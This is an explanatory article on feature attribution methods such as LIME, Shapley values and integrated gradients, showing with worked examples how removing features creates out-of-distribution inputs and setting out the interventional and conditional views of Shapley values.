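# Bias and out-of-distribution failures in explanations of machine learning models

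## How explanations by removing features work, and where unfamiliar inputs come in

A feature attribution explains one of a machine learning model's predictions by giving each part of the input a score for its importance. These parts, called features, can be words in a sentence, patches of pixels in a photograph or columns in a table. For images, software usually displays the scores over the picture as a heat map, called a saliency map.

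Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu from a patient's record. The explanation shows that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and the lack of fatigue counted against it, so a doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. Saliency maps serve the same purpose. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made a saliency map for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, positive around the rim and negative inside, which they took to mean that the network focuses on a lesion's boundary.

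Many methods compute such scores by removing features and observing how the model's output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 published methods that do this. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model output it observes, and how it summarizes the results into an explanation. The first choice is difficult because nearly every model requires a complete input. An image network, for example, cannot accept a photograph with a hole in it, so the method has to fill the hole. The replacement function is the rule for what to fill it with.

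### LIME

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, treats the model as a black box and fits a much simpler model to its behaviour around one input. For an image, it works as follows.

1. Divide the image into "super-pixels", which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make a copy in which a random selection of patches keeps its pixels and the rest turn grey. Record the selection as a string $z'$ of ones (kept) and zeros (grey).
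3. Run the model $f$ on the copy $z$ and note its score for the class in question.
4. Repeat many times. One of the timings in the paper used 5,000 copies.
5. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that predicts the noted scores from the ones and zeros. Copies that resemble the original $x$ get more weight.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

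where $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The coefficients $w$ are the attribution. To keep the result readable, LIME allows only a fixed number of non-zero coefficients, ten in one of the image examples. For text the same procedure drops words instead of greying patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues name some limits of their method. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label. If the model's behaviour is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear summary. They say little about the grey patches. The number of patches kept is random, so the copies range from almost intact to almost entirely grey, and most look nothing like the ordinary photographs the network learned from.

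### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The method needs a value function $v(S)$, meaning the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

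$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracket on the right is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering. So the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orderings, and these values add up to the difference between the full prediction and the output with no features.

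Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with the input $(1,1)$, replacing missing features with zero. If $x_1$ is added first, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ is added and raises it to 1, so the increase is attributed to $x_2$. In the other order, it is attributed to $x_1$. Averaged over both orders, each feature's contribution is one half.

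Now suppose the two features are always equal in the training data. The calculation still uses the model's outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. A different model, $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1^2$, gives the same predictions on every realistic input, yet its Shapley values are 1 and 0. The two explanations differ only because the models differ on inputs outside the data.

The popular version of the method is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among explanations that add up feature scores in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction; a missing feature must get no credit; and a feature whose contribution grows or stays the same when the model changes must not lose credit. The theorem leaves $v$ open, and two readings of $v$ compete:

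$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. Conditional values, on the left, average over what the missing features tend to be given the ones that remain. Interventional values, on the right, draw the missing features from the data without regard to the ones that remain. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independent features to make the computation practical, and the interventional version became the default in their software. The two agree when features are independent. When they are not, independent draws can pair an age of eight with a driving licence.

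The number of combinations makes the problem worse. Twenty features give more than a million sets $S$, only one of which leaves the input unchanged, so practical versions use only a sample of the sets. Sundararajan and colleagues speculated in 2017 that some of these mixtures of input and stand-in values would be very unlike the training data and could distort the scores.

### Integrated gradients

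Their own method, integrated gradients, works differently. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input value moves slightly. The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature that matters. For example, suppose a function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

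Integrated gradients gets round this by choosing a baseline input $x'$, moving in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

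No step of this method switches off an individual feature, and Covert and colleagues do not count it among their 26 methods. Still, the baseline acts as a replacement function because it defines what it means for a feature to be absent. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, so the path runs through a series of darkened copies of the original. For text, they set the vector that represents each word to zero, and they acknowledge that this corresponds to no valid text. The choice of baseline affects the scores. A pixel that is black in the original gets a score of exactly zero against a black baseline, however much the model relies on it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. In the product example above, moving the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the scores from one half each to 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and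 they ask researchers to state the baseline or value function alongside every heat map.

### What fills the gap

Researchers have tried a good many replacement functions. The table gives the main ones, with $x_S$ for the features that stay.

| What stands in for the removed features | Output the method uses | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | $f(x_S, 0)$ | Occlusion, which slides a blank patch across an image |
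| Default values $r$ chosen by the user | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | LIME for images, with grey patches |
| A blurred version of the same region | Output on the partly blurred image | Meaningful Perturbations, which searches for a region whose blurring lowers the score |
| A sample $\tilde{x}$ from a generative model | $f(x_S, \tilde{x}_{\bar S})$ | FIDO-CA, which paints plausible content into the gap |
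| Values from the data, ignoring the kept features | $v_{\text{int}}(S)$ | The default in the SHAP software |
| Values from the data, given the kept features | $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ | SHAP as first defined |

Blurring removes only part of the information in an image, because large, smooth objects such as mountains stay recognisable. For text, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its vector to zero, replacing it with a special MASK token, averaging over words that might have stood there, and blocking the model's attention to that position.

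A network processes black and grey as pixel values like any others, even though they look neutral to a person. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trace the popularity of black to a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model, but they find no good justification for applying that rule when only part of an image is blacked out.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the distribution of the training data would not produce it. For a model that is pretrained and then fine-tuned on a particular task, Hase and colleagues count only the fine-tuning data. In their example, someone fine-tunes the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with MASK. Every explanation then depends on the same number, the model's output for MASK alone, and no example in the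 fine-tuning data taught the model what that output should be.

### Faithfulness and two ways to score it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the more convincing explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached them. Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot establish faithfulness. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method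 is for a given model, task or kind of input.

A heat map does make a checkable claim, namely that some parts of the input matter more than others. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, turned the check into two scores. Let $E$ be the features that the explanation marks as important, $\hat{y}$ the class that the model predicts for the full input, and $f(\cdot)_{\hat{y}}$ its confidence in that class. Then

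$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \text{ with only } E \text{ kept})_{\hat{y}},$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \text{ with } E \text{ removed})_{\hat{y}}.$$

A good explanation has low Sufficiency, meaning the model stays confident when given only the marked features, and high Comprehensiveness, meaning its confidence falls when they are removed. Because both scores depend on how many features are marked, DeYoung and colleagues average them over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the top 50%. On film reviews, LIME reached a Comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a Sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random feature scores.

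Either score can also be negative. On the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, LIME's average Sufficiency was −0.079, so on average the model was more confident with fragments of the text than with all of it. The discarded text may have counted against the answer, or the model may react strangely to fragments. The score cannot distinguish these two causes because its formula, like the explanation methods, depends on a replacement function to define "kept" and "removed".

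### An invented example

In an invented example, a model scores a scan 0.90 for "tumour". To find out which regions matter, an analyst covers them one at a time with a black square. Covering the tumour lowers the score to 0.15, but covering an empty corner also lowers it, to 0.30, because a black square anywhere on the scan pushes this model towards "healthy".

| Region | Score after a black square | Importance (0.90 minus that score) |
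|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Empty corner | 0.30 | 0.60 |

On the heat map, the corner is four-fifths as bright as the tumour. If the analyst had filled the corner with something truly neutral, the score would have been 0.88 and the corner's importance 0.02. The other 0.58 comes from the square. Some of the tumour's 0.75 may also come from the square, but the analyst can't find out how much by simple subtraction, because the effects of removing the tumour and adding the square need not add up.

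The test does not catch the mistake if it uses the same squares. An explanation that marked only the corner would get a high Comprehensiveness score, 0.60, even though the corner is empty. Real networks also behave like this. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a standard image classifier labeled it "crossword puzzle", an instance of what they call missingness bias.

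### Three failures that look alike

In the tumour example, the scan is ordinary, and the model may work well on ordinary scans. The explanation method created the unfamiliar input by painting the square.

A model can also learn a biased signal, in which case the fault lies with the model and its data, not the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME correctly showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word is a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task.

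An input can also be unfamiliar before anyone removes features from it, as when a scan comes from a type of machine that the training data did not include. The prediction itself is then doubtful, and even a faithful attribution only describes how the model reached it.

These are easy to confuse. A radiologist who sees the corner highlighted might suspect a spurious signal, such as a stamp that one hospital prints there, and ask the engineers to clean the data and retrain. That would fix nothing, because the corner is empty. If there were a neutral way to remove the corner, it would distinguish the two cases, because the score would fall if the model relied on a stamp and stay near 0.88 if it did not. The two can also overlap. If many healthy scans in the training data had black borders, black squares would push the score towards "healthy" because of something the model learned from biased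 data.

Researchers hold four different views on how to interpret the corner's 0.60. The first is that any response of the trained model is fair evidence, including the drop to 0.30. The second is that test inputs must resemble real data, so the corner should be filled with plausible tissue instead of black. The third, called social alignment, is that an explanation must mean what its reader takes it to mean, and a reader of this heat map would think the corner contains evidence of a tumour. The fourth is that the model should be trained on many inputs with missing features, so that a black square is no longer an unfamiliar input.

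## The view that any response of the trained model is fair evidence

On this view, the drop from 0.90 to 0.30 when a black square covered an empty corner of the scan is a fact about the model like any other. A trained model is a fixed function that computes an output for every possible input, using the same arithmetic for strange images as for ordinary ones. If an explanation is meant to report which parts of its input the model uses, there is no obvious reason to query the model only on inputs that look natural.

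Realistic inputs often cannot show which features a model uses. Suppose that every record in a bank's data lists the same figure under "salary" and "taxable income", and that the bank's model reads only one of them. No realistic record reveals which one, because the two figures never differ. Finding out requires entering a record in which the two figures differ. An auditor who checks whether a model uses gender similarly changes that entry and leaves the others alone, even if the resulting applicant is improbable. This kind of test also doesn't require a theory of which inputs are realistic.

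### The causal argument

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the case in terms of cause and effect, distinguishing a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The two usually match, but a clerk can type 120 kg into the form of a patient who weighs 70 kg.

Observing a value and setting it have different consequences. If a patient's record shows a high weight, the blood pressure is probably high too, since the two share causes. But if a clerk types a higher weight into the record, the blood pressure entry doesn't change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(X = x)$ for setting a value, to distinguish this from observing one.

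Inside the computer, the inputs are the causes and the output is their effect. This holds whatever causes what in the outside world, where a disease may cause the very symptoms that a model uses to predict it. To measure the effect of the inputs in a set $S$, one sets them to the values $x_S$ and lets the rest vary as they normally do. Setting some inputs does not affect the others, so the others keep their ordinary joint distribution:

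$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] = v_{\text{int}}(S).$$

The result is the value function used in interventional Shapley values. The missing inputs stay realistic in relation to one another but not to the inputs that were kept.

Lundberg and Lee treated this quantity as a convenient approximation to conditional values. Janzing and colleagues argued that it was itself the right quantity, and they warned other researchers against trying to improve the software by estimating conditional values more accurately.

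Their experiments add less than their argument does. They used linear models and took the true contribution of feature $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. In 1,000 runs on simulated data and another 1,000 on smartphone motion data, interventional values came closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a linear model this standard is the interventional Shapley value, so the interventional estimates could differ from it only through sampling error. Someone who preferred conditional values would have chosen a different standard.

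### Two correlated features

To illustrate the calculation, let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

| Features kept | What the method averages | $v_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x_1$ over the data | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1, whatever $x_2$ is | 1 |
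| $x_2$ | $x_1$ over the data, with $x_2$ held at 1 | 0 |
| Both | $f(1,1)$ | 1 |

Adding $x_1$ raises the output by 1 whether it comes first or second, and adding $x_2$ never changes it:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.$$

The unused feature gets no credit, as it should on this view. The calculation does not use the correlation of 0.8. Conditional values would give $x_2$ some of the credit, because a high $x_2$ makes a high $x_1$ more likely.

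The third row of the table requires unusual inputs. Among real inputs with $x_2 = 1$, the other feature averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and it falls below −1 about once in 700 cases. When the features are drawn independently, it falls below −1 about 16% of the time. The unusual inputs make no difference for this model, since $f$ is equally simple everywhere.

### Credit only for features the model uses

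*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) makes the zero for $x_2$ a formal requirement called Dummy. A feature must get a score of zero if changing it never changes the output, whatever values the other features take. The uniqueness theorem for SHAP does not guarantee this, because its conditions concern the value function $v$, and a feature that $f$ ignores can still affect $v$ if $v$ accounts for correlations.

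They demonstrated the problem using a linear model that predicts diabetes progression from ten features, fitted to data on 442 patients. Fitting gave seven features a coefficient of zero, yet conditional values gave all seven some credit. This could be serious in a fairness review, where an explanation might suggest that a model is sensitive to a protected characteristic even though the company had made sure the model ignores it.

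Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, fills the gaps from one fixed reference input $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

They proved that this is the only method that satisfies Dummy, four other requirements, and some technical conditions. When two models are added together, each feature's score for the combined model must be the sum of its scores for the two models. Scores must not depend on a feature's units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value must not lower its score. Features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values in both the input and the baseline must get equal scores. Averaging Baseline Shapley over many baselines drawn from the data gives interventional Shapley values, which still satisfy Dummy.

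The choice of baseline remains open, as it does for integrated gradients. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* says that an all-zeros baseline can give odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Sundararajan and Najmi saw some advantage in this freedom to choose. To explain a refused loan, for example, one can set the baseline's age to the applicant's, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change.

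The phrase "whatever values the other features take" in Dummy includes combinations that never occur, even though the requirement sounds like common sense. The bank's model makes the same predictions on real records whether it reads salary or taxable income, yet Dummy requires opposite explanations in the two cases. Someone who doubts that behaviour on impossible inputs matters has no reason to accept the requirement in this form, so it is more a statement of the view than an argument for it.

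Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took a more moderate position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that each version of Shapley values suits a different purpose. They were partly answering Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), who in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* saw the existence of rival versions as a serious problem for the whole approach. According to Chen and colleagues, interventional values are "true to the model" and suit questions about a particular model. Conditional values are "true to the data" and did better in their test on a question about biology. They thought that most uses of explainable AI involve questions about a particular model.

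Their example of the first kind is a bank. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default, and ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values. Then they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in order of rank, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much more with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

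This result was close to inevitable because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds. Setting feature $i$ to its average $\mu_i$ lowers the log odds by $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's coefficient. That is also the formula for the feature's interventional Shapley value, and Chen and colleagues explained the result this way. Real applicants can rarely change one entry alone, since paying off a debt also changes their savings. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes the broader criticism that being true to the model takes the model out of the context in which people use it, which does not help in judging its impact on real populations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

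### What a reader can learn from the scores

Even if one grants the causal argument and computes interventional values exactly, a reader might still learn little from them about how the model treats real cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) formalizes this worry in theorems about tabular data.

Their definition starts with what the reader already knows about the model, for instance that it is a decision tree. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that fit this knowledge. Seeing the prediction at $x_0$ narrows the set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions with the same output at $x_0$. Seeing the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also have the same explanation there. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample $Z$ of $n$ points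 from the data, there is a positive probability that

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_Z \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_Z,$$

where $|_Z$ means that only the outputs on the sample count. In words, the explanation must rule out some pattern of predictions on real data that the prediction alone left possible.

One of their results concerns functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. Interventional SHAP is informative about such functions if the data cover the whole space, but uninformative when the data lie only on the diagonal of a square, so that the two features are always equal, and the reader knows that the model's average output is zero.

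The smallest version, with four cells, is easy to work out by hand. The data visit only the lower left and upper right cells, equally often. Let the output in the upper right be $a$, which makes the lower left $-a$. The other two cells stay empty. Call the output $r$ in the lower right and $l$ in the upper left. For an input in the upper right cell,

$$\phi_1 = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{r - l}{4}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{a}{2} - \frac{r - l}{4}.$$

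Once the reader has seen the prediction $a$, they have nothing more to learn about real inputs. The division of credit between the two features depends entirely on $r$ and $l$, the outputs in cells that contain no data points. If outputs range from −1 to 1 and $a = 0.6$, then $\phi_1$ can be anything from −0.2 to 0.8 even though the predictions on real inputs stay the same.

Explanations of a complex model can be uninformative even when the data fill the space. Günther and colleagues proved this for interventional SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions at a finite number of other points, by isolating each in a tiny region, and still produce the same scores. Collecting any finite number of additional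 explanations does not help. The scores become informative if the depth has a known limit.

The standard is strict because it depends on what a reader can rule out with certainty. A deep tree fitted to real data is unlikely to be as contrived as the ones in the proof, and Günther and colleagues accept that such explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. They are concerned with legal and safety-critical uses. The definition also counts only behaviour on real data. In the four-cell example, the scores do carry information about $r$ and $l$, and a defender of unrestricted queries can answer that those outputs are part of the model too.

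### What analysts found clear

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate question of whether people can use these explanations. It compared eight versions of Shapley values in a study with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants made 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. Each screen showed a model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. They did not know which version they were seeing.

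The table gives the results as odds ratios. For clarity, 1 is the average across explanations, and for confidence, it is the level with no explanation.

| Version | What stands in for missing features | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-marginal | Each feature drawn separately from the data | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Counterfactual | Values from altered cases that reach a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 |
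| Conditional | Values that fit the kept features | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Marginal (interventional) | Missing features drawn together, ignoring the kept ones | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Mean baseline | The average | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Any value in the range, all equally likely | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases whose scores fall in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Zero baseline | Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 |

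Participants found the joint-marginal version, which ignores every dependence between features, the clearest. Its inputs are even less realistic than those of standard interventional values, which keep the missing features consistent with each other. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier for people to follow.

The evidence for that is thin. The uniform version also ignores all dependence, and participants found it more confusing than average. Standard interventional values did not differ significantly from the average, and they scored slightly below conditional values. An explanation can also be clear without being faithful. No version reliably improved the accuracy of decisions, but several made participants more confident, and conditional values did so most. This gain in confidence without accuracy is a reason for caution about conditional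 values, but it doesn't show that interventional values are right.

### Behaviour that no user will meet

Anyone who accepts every response of the model as evidence must also accept explanations that depend on inputs no user will ever encounter. Sundararajan and Najmi conceded that Baseline Shapley is likely to produce unrealistic images that mix black pixels with pixels from the original.

The effect can be large. Take the two correlated features again, and suppose a second model also outputs $x_1$ but adds 10 wherever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by more than 2. Fewer than one in a thousand real inputs fall in that region, so the two models agree on almost all the data, and both output 1 at $(1,1)$. But when the method holds $x_2$ at 1 and draws $x_1$ independently, about 16% of the draws land in the region. The interventional values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ change from 1 and 0 to roughly 0.21 and 0.78.

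A defender can fairly say that the second model does use $x_2$ and that the explanation reveals this, which a developer looking for hidden faults would want to know. But a user with the input $(1,1)$ would see $x_2$ ranked as by far the more important feature, even though any value of $x_2$ up to 3 would give that user the same result. The user would probably feel misled, which is the basis of the objection from readers' expectations.

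## The view that test inputs must resemble real data

Training fits a model's outputs only where there are data. Elsewhere, the outputs depend on arbitrary details such as the type of model, its random starting weights or where a decision tree made its last split. Two equally accurate models can give very different outputs for an eight-year-old with a driving licence, and nobody has checked either output against a real case. An explanation that averages over such inputs reflects these arbitrary details as well as the evidence the model normally uses. On this view, the analyst should replace a removed feature only with values that could plausibly occur alongside the rest of the input.

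### Shuffled columns and extrapolation

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, made the argument about permutation importance, a popular measure of how much a model relies on a feature across a whole dataset. The analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that each row receives another row's value, and records how much the model's error grows:

$$VI_j = \sum_i \left[L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr)\right],$$

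where $L$ is the error on one row and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled value of feature $j$. In a medical table, shuffling the pregnancy column would make pregnant men as common as pregnant women.

To find out how much this matters, they generated data from a linear formula with ten features, so they knew the correct ranking. Two features had a correlation of 0.9 and the same coefficient as three independent features. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature whose coefficient was 20% larger. A linear regression ranked all the features correctly from the same shuffled data. Shuffling is therefore harmless for a model that extrapolates well, but causes errors with flexible models that extrapolate poorly.

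A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome was $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. The real points lay along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling moved many of them into the empty corners. A decision tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each box. A box that reaches into an empty corner contains training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, so moving $x_2$ alone could change the prediction substantially. Neural networks failed differently, with predictions across 100 of them varying far more in the corners than near the diagonal.

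Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a feature's new value from its distribution given the other features, or training a new model without the feature. In their simulations, these alternatives agreed. They also gave correlated features less importance, because each can partly replace the other. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when the model was retrained without it. All the alternatives need at least one more model, and the title of the 2021 version, written with Zhou, includes the phrase "There Is No Free Variable Importance". Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat the warning and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

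In these simulations, a score counts as correct if it matches the formula that generated the data. The forest is a different function that does split on $x_2$, so someone who wants to know what the forest computes could accept a high score for $x_2$ as accurate. Retraining is even less suited to that purpose, since it measures a model nobody is using. The argument is most convincing for people who use a model to learn about the world, such as a biologist looking for relevant genes.

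### Conditional Shapley values

For a single prediction, the same principle leads to conditional Shapley values. Their value function $v_{\text{cond}}$ averages the model's output over realistic inputs that have the same values for the kept features.

Take again the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input $(1,1)$. The value function is the same as in the interventional calculation except when only $x_2$ is kept. Among inputs with $x_2 = 1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.8, so $v_{\text{cond}}(\{2\}) = 0.8$ instead of 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

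$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4.$$

Conditional values give $x_2$ 40% of the credit although the model never uses it, which is the obvious objection to them. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, whether or not the feature appears in the model's formula. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ can predict most of the output.

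They add that the formula is a poor guide in any case, because many formulas can describe the same behaviour. Suppose that the two features are identical in the data, still with mean 0, and consider

$$g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2.$$

The bracket is zero for every real input, so $g$ always gives the same prediction as $f$. The two value functions at $(1,1)$ are:

| Features kept | $v_{\text{int}}$ for $g$ | $v_{\text{cond}}$ for $g$ |
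|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $11 \cdot 1 - 10 \cdot 0 = 11$ | 1, since $x_2$ must also be 1 |
| $x_2$ | $11 \cdot 0 - 10 \cdot 1 = -10$ | 1, since $x_1$ must also be 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(11-0) + \tfrac12(1+10) = 11, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(-10-0) + \tfrac12(1-11) = -10,$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5.$$

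For $f$, the interventional values are 1 and 0, and the conditional values are again 0.5 and 0.5. Replacing the 10 in $g$ with a million would change the interventional values enormously without changing any prediction on real data. Two models that agree on the data always have the same conditional values, because those values depend only on the data and the model's predictions on it.

However, the conditional values do not show a weakness in $g$. Suppose that a faulty sensor starts to report $x_2$ as 0.9 when it should be 1. The output of $f$ stays at 1, while that of $g$ doubles to 2. A developer would want to know about this weakness before using $g$.

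### Hidden use of a sensitive feature

A fairness review can miss a real problem as well as raise the false alarms that worried Sundararajan and Najmi. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex was edited. The new network had the same accuracy and gave the same prediction for over 98.5% of people, but its interventional value for sex fell to zero. The conditional values for the two networks were similar.

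If the first network treated women unfairly, the second does too, and an auditor who used interventional values would miss it. But a conditional value for sex is weak evidence of unfairness by itself. When sex is the only feature kept, $v_{\text{cond}}$ is the network's average output for people of that sex. An auditor can compare the averages for men and women without Shapley values, and cannot tell from either calculation whether the network reconstructs sex from other columns or responds to differences in jobs and working hours that it would use anyway.

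### A test with a known answer

Frye and colleagues ran another experiment in which they knew which features an explanation should score highest. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to those five features.

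Interventional values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Mixing feature values from points with different hidden values creates new outliers, which the detector reacts to. The task suits the argument unusually well, since independent draws produce the mismatches the model is meant to detect. The researchers could also sample from the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data cannot do.

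Conditional values also appeal to scientists because, as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional value function approaches the true probability of the outcome given the kept features. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use, predicting whether people had taken LSD based on their use of ten other drugs. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of the ten, and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results matched the conditional values of a single forest. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) has a related theorem showing that, for an ideal predictor and realistic replacements, whether a set of features suffices for a prediction becomes a question of statistical dependence in the data. Such explanations are informative about the data but less useful for finding a quirk in one model.

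### Estimating the conditional averages

A dataset rarely contains enough rows that match the kept features exactly, so software has to estimate the conditional averages. One route is to train a generative model that fills in missing features, and then to average the original model's output over its samples. The other is to train a surrogate $h$ that predicts the original model's output from an incomplete row, by minimising

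$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - h(x_S)\bigr|^2$$

over many rows and many sets $S$. The best possible guess under squared error is the average, so a perfect surrogate would equal $v_{\text{cond}}$.

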